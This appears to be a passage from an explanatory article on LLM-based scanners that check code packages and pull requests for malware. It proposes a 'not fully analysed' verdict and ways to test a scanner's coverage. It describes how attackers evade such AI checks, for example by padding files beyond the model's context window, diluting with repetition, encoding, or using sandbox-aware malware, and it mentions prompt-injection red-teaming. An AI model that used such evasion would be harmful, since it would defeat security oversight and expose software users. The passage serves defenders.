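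Failing open makes sense when the model is one of several checks. If the model's provider has an outage, a scanner that fails closed can stop every merge, including urgent security fixes. An attacker could also delay a team's work by submitting oversized files or using up a shared spending cap.

The number of files in a public registry is another argument for counting unread files as benign, and it is why Noirot Ferrand and colleagues do so. Their single-call scanner left 3.2% of files unread. If Socket failed to read the same share of the 17 million package versions it scans in a quarter, 544,000 would need another check. At 15 minutes each, those checks would require about 260 full-time analysts. The share across the registry could be quite different, because the 3.2% comes from a curated collection in which half the files are malicious.

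Failing closed makes more sense for a company that reviews its own pull requests. It has far fewer files to check, and its reviewers can ask a colleague to split a large change or explain a bundle. If automated checks cleared nine-tenths of those 320 files, reviewing the other 32 would take one person about eight hours. The company also has a strong reason to fail closed, because an attacker can deliberately make a file too long for the scanner to read.

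Lamb and colleagues say Datadog's scanner, BewAIre, starts with merged pull requests and pages or alerts security engineers when it finds something suspicious. This avoids delaying programmers, but malicious code could run before an engineer responds. Alerting also does nothing about unread code unless the scanner treats unread code as a reason for an alert.

### How would a "not fully analysed" verdict work?

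A scanner needs a third verdict because "benign" and "malicious" are both wrong for a file it has only partly read. Binarly's product, which analyses compiled software, is an existing example. If a component contains too much executable code, the product skips the code but keeps the component in the results. A tab called "Reduced analysis coverage" lists the component's name, location, code size and the reason for the exclusion. Because the limit counts only executable code, an attacker can't exceed it by adding data.

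For an LLM scanner, the record should identify the exact file by its hash and list which parts the model read, which parts it didn't, and why. It should also name the model and any other checks that ran. Suppose a pull request contains a bundle of 400,000 tokens and the scanner can read only the first 190,000:

1. The model finds nothing suspicious. The scanner compares the tokens it sent with the file's total and records tokens 190,001 to 400,000 as unread.
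2. It reports "not fully analysed", and the build pipeline (the automated steps between a code change and a release) stops the merge.
3. The pipeline sends the unread part to other checks, such as a chunked scan or a test run in isolation. If one of them finds malware, the verdict becomes "malicious". If the model reads the rest and finds nothing, it becomes "benign".
4. If some code is still unread, a reviewer decides what to do. The reviewer might ask for the original source files, so that the pipeline can build the bundle itself, or might accept the risk and give a reason.
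5. The pipeline stores the decision with the file's hash. It can apply the decision to an identical file later, but a changed file needs a new scan. A stricter rule could still keep partly read code out of systems that handle passwords or payments.

On GitHub, the result of each scan could map onto the existing outcomes like this:

| Result of the scan | Verdict | GitHub outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Model read everything and found nothing | Benign | Success |
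| Model found malware, even if some code is unread | Malicious | Failure |
| Model found nothing, but some code is unread | Not fully analysed | Action required |
| Model refused, or the scan ran out of time or money | Not fully analysed | Action required |

GitHub says a failure, timeout or "action required" result usually means someone must review the details before merging. Reporting an incomplete scan as "neutral" would let the change through.

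The third verdict stops being useful if reviewers see it so often that they approve it automatically. Lamb and colleagues considered a false-positive rate above 10% in their early prototypes unsustainable. An incomplete scan interrupts reviewers just as a false alarm does. Sending unread code to automated checks first reduces these interruptions.

### Which checks work without a context window?

Conventional tools can examine code that never reaches the model. The analysis that Schneier quotes lists signature rules, parsing and measures of randomness, among others.

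Signature rules match known text or patterns, such as a web address from an earlier attack. A program can apply them to a very long file one piece at a time. But the rules miss malware that nobody has described yet, and an attacker can often avoid a match by encoding the text.

A parser works out a program's structure, so a rule can look for an operation wherever it occurs, regardless of names and spacing. While slicing code, CASHEWS recorded which files could create and run new code at run time. Among files over 25,000 tokens, 23 of the 166 malicious ones and 9 of the 346 benign ones could do this. This is a useful clue, but a rule based on it alone would miss 86% of these malicious files. Parsers are also less reliable when the function to be called is determined only at run time.

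Conventional tools can have size limits too. Codacy, a code-analysis service, limits files to 150 KB because, it explains, large source files are typically generated or depend on a third party. Qlty's *Known Issues and Limits* gives a maximum of 2 MB per file and 1,024 levels of nesting. If the scanner and its backup both skip large files, an attacker can evade both with the same file.

Randomness checks look for encrypted, compressed or encoded data. A common measure is Shannon entropy, the average amount of information per character:

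*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is each character's share of the text. Random bytes score close to 8 bits. Base64, a common way to encode data as text, scores at most about 6, and ordinary English scores a little over 4. A rule that flags high scores will catch many encoded programs, but also harmless images and fonts stored in a bundle.

The rule would probably miss the giant array in ai-sdk-ollama. A list of only digits and commas uses 11 different characters, so its entropy can't exceed log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits per character, which is lower than that of English. Averaging over the whole file can also hide a small encoded program. In a 4 MB file, 10 KB of encoded data is only 0.25% of the text, so the check should measure short stretches separately.

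A sandbox is an isolated machine on which the scanner can install and run a package while recording what it does. If the code reads a fake password and tries to send it to another machine, the sandbox can record both steps regardless of the file's length. But the sandbox can only record the behavior of code that runs. Malware can wait for a certain date, check for signs of a test machine, or act only when another program calls a particular function. If it acts at random in one run out of ten, ten runs have a 65% chance of catching it (1 − 0.9¹⁰). More runs on the same machine won't help if the malware acts only on a particular company's network.

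A company can also limit the harm from malware that every check has missed. It can turn off npm's installation scripts, keep passwords off the machines that build its software, and let those machines connect only to approved addresses. But some packages don't work without their scripts, and attackers may be able to send stolen data through an approved service. The finished program may also need the passwords and network access withheld during the build, and malware that waits until the program runs has the same access as the program.

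### Are size and repetition good warning signs?

Size alone is a poor reason to suspect a file. In Noirot Ferrand and colleagues' collection, long files were about twice as common among the benign files as among the malicious ones. If the same ratio held in a registry where one file in 1,000 is malicious, only about one long file in 2,100 would be malicious. Undiscovered malware could change this estimate.

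A sudden increase in size is more informative. If a date-formatting library grows from 20 KB to 4 MB in a minor update, the maintainers should be able to explain why. They may have started bundling their dependencies, so the increase justifies a closer look but not an automatic block.

Repetition is a better sign of padding, but entropy does not measure it. The sentence "You're absolutely right!" has an entropy of about 4.0 bits per character, and repeating it 20,000 times does not change that figure. A compression program would shrink the repeated text to a tiny fraction of its length by storing the sentence once and referring back to it. The scanner could therefore flag long stretches that compress unusually well.

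Some legitimate files, such as data tables, are also highly repetitive, and an attacker can avoid repetition by padding the file with real library code. Crude repetition may not need a special rule anyway, since most models in Cloudflare's test were more likely to flag scripts with very many added comments. Size and repetition are more useful for deciding how to scan a file than for deciding whether it is malicious.

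### How can a buyer test a scanner's coverage?

A buyer can measure coverage by hiding harmless markers in long files and recording which ones the scanner reports. Each marker has to be something the scanner is designed to flag. For a vulnerability scanner, it could be an invented password written into the code. For a malware scanner, it could be a short function that resembles password theft but handles only made-up data and sends nothing outside the test machine.

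The test should start with the marker alone, to confirm that the scanner recognises it. The buyer can then put one marker in each file, either at the beginning, a quarter of the way through, in the middle, three-quarters of the way through or at the end. Files of 25,000, 100,000, 400,000 and 1.6 million tokens would cover most of the limits described so far. The surrounding code should come from real bundles. Testing five different markers at each position and size takes 100 scans, and another 20 scans of the same bundles without markers would reveal false alarms.

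GitHub estimates that a review at Copilot's default level of effort costs $0.25 to $5, so 120 scans would cost between $30 and $600. Large files would probably push the bill towards the upper end.

The pattern of misses can suggest a cause:

| What the buyer sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The scanner misses every marker after a fixed point | Truncation |
| It misses markers in the middle, but not the same ones each time | Dilution |
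| It misses every marker above a certain file size | Skipped files |
| It misses markers in one type of file at any length | A filter on file type or name |

If the product accepts custom instructions, the buyer can separate truncation from dilution more directly by giving each marker a unique label and telling the model to list every label it finds. If the model lists a label but doesn't flag the code beside it, the model received the code and misjudged it. A missing label is less conclusive, because the model may have received it and overlooked it.

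Five scans are too few to measure dilution at any one position. If the scanner finds all the markers in *n* scans, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95% confidence, which is 45% for five scans and 11% for the 25 scans at each file size. To rule out a miss rate above 5%, the buyer needs 59 scans without a miss.

The buyer should also put markers in package.json, in a minified file and in a pull request with several hundred files, since some products skip files because of their type or number. For every missed marker, the buyer should note whether the pipeline would have allowed the merge and whether the product reported a gap, because a result of "not fully analysed" still gives the team a chance to catch what the scanner missed.

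A private repository keeps the markers from triggering other people's scanners. The buyer should not show the markers to the vendor in advance, and should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or the size limits. Lamb and colleagues went further and had Datadog's own attack specialists try to fool BewAIre with prompt injection and other deception. That kind of test is worthwhile even if the scanner finds every marker, because markers are meant to be noticed and real malware may be written to look ordinary.
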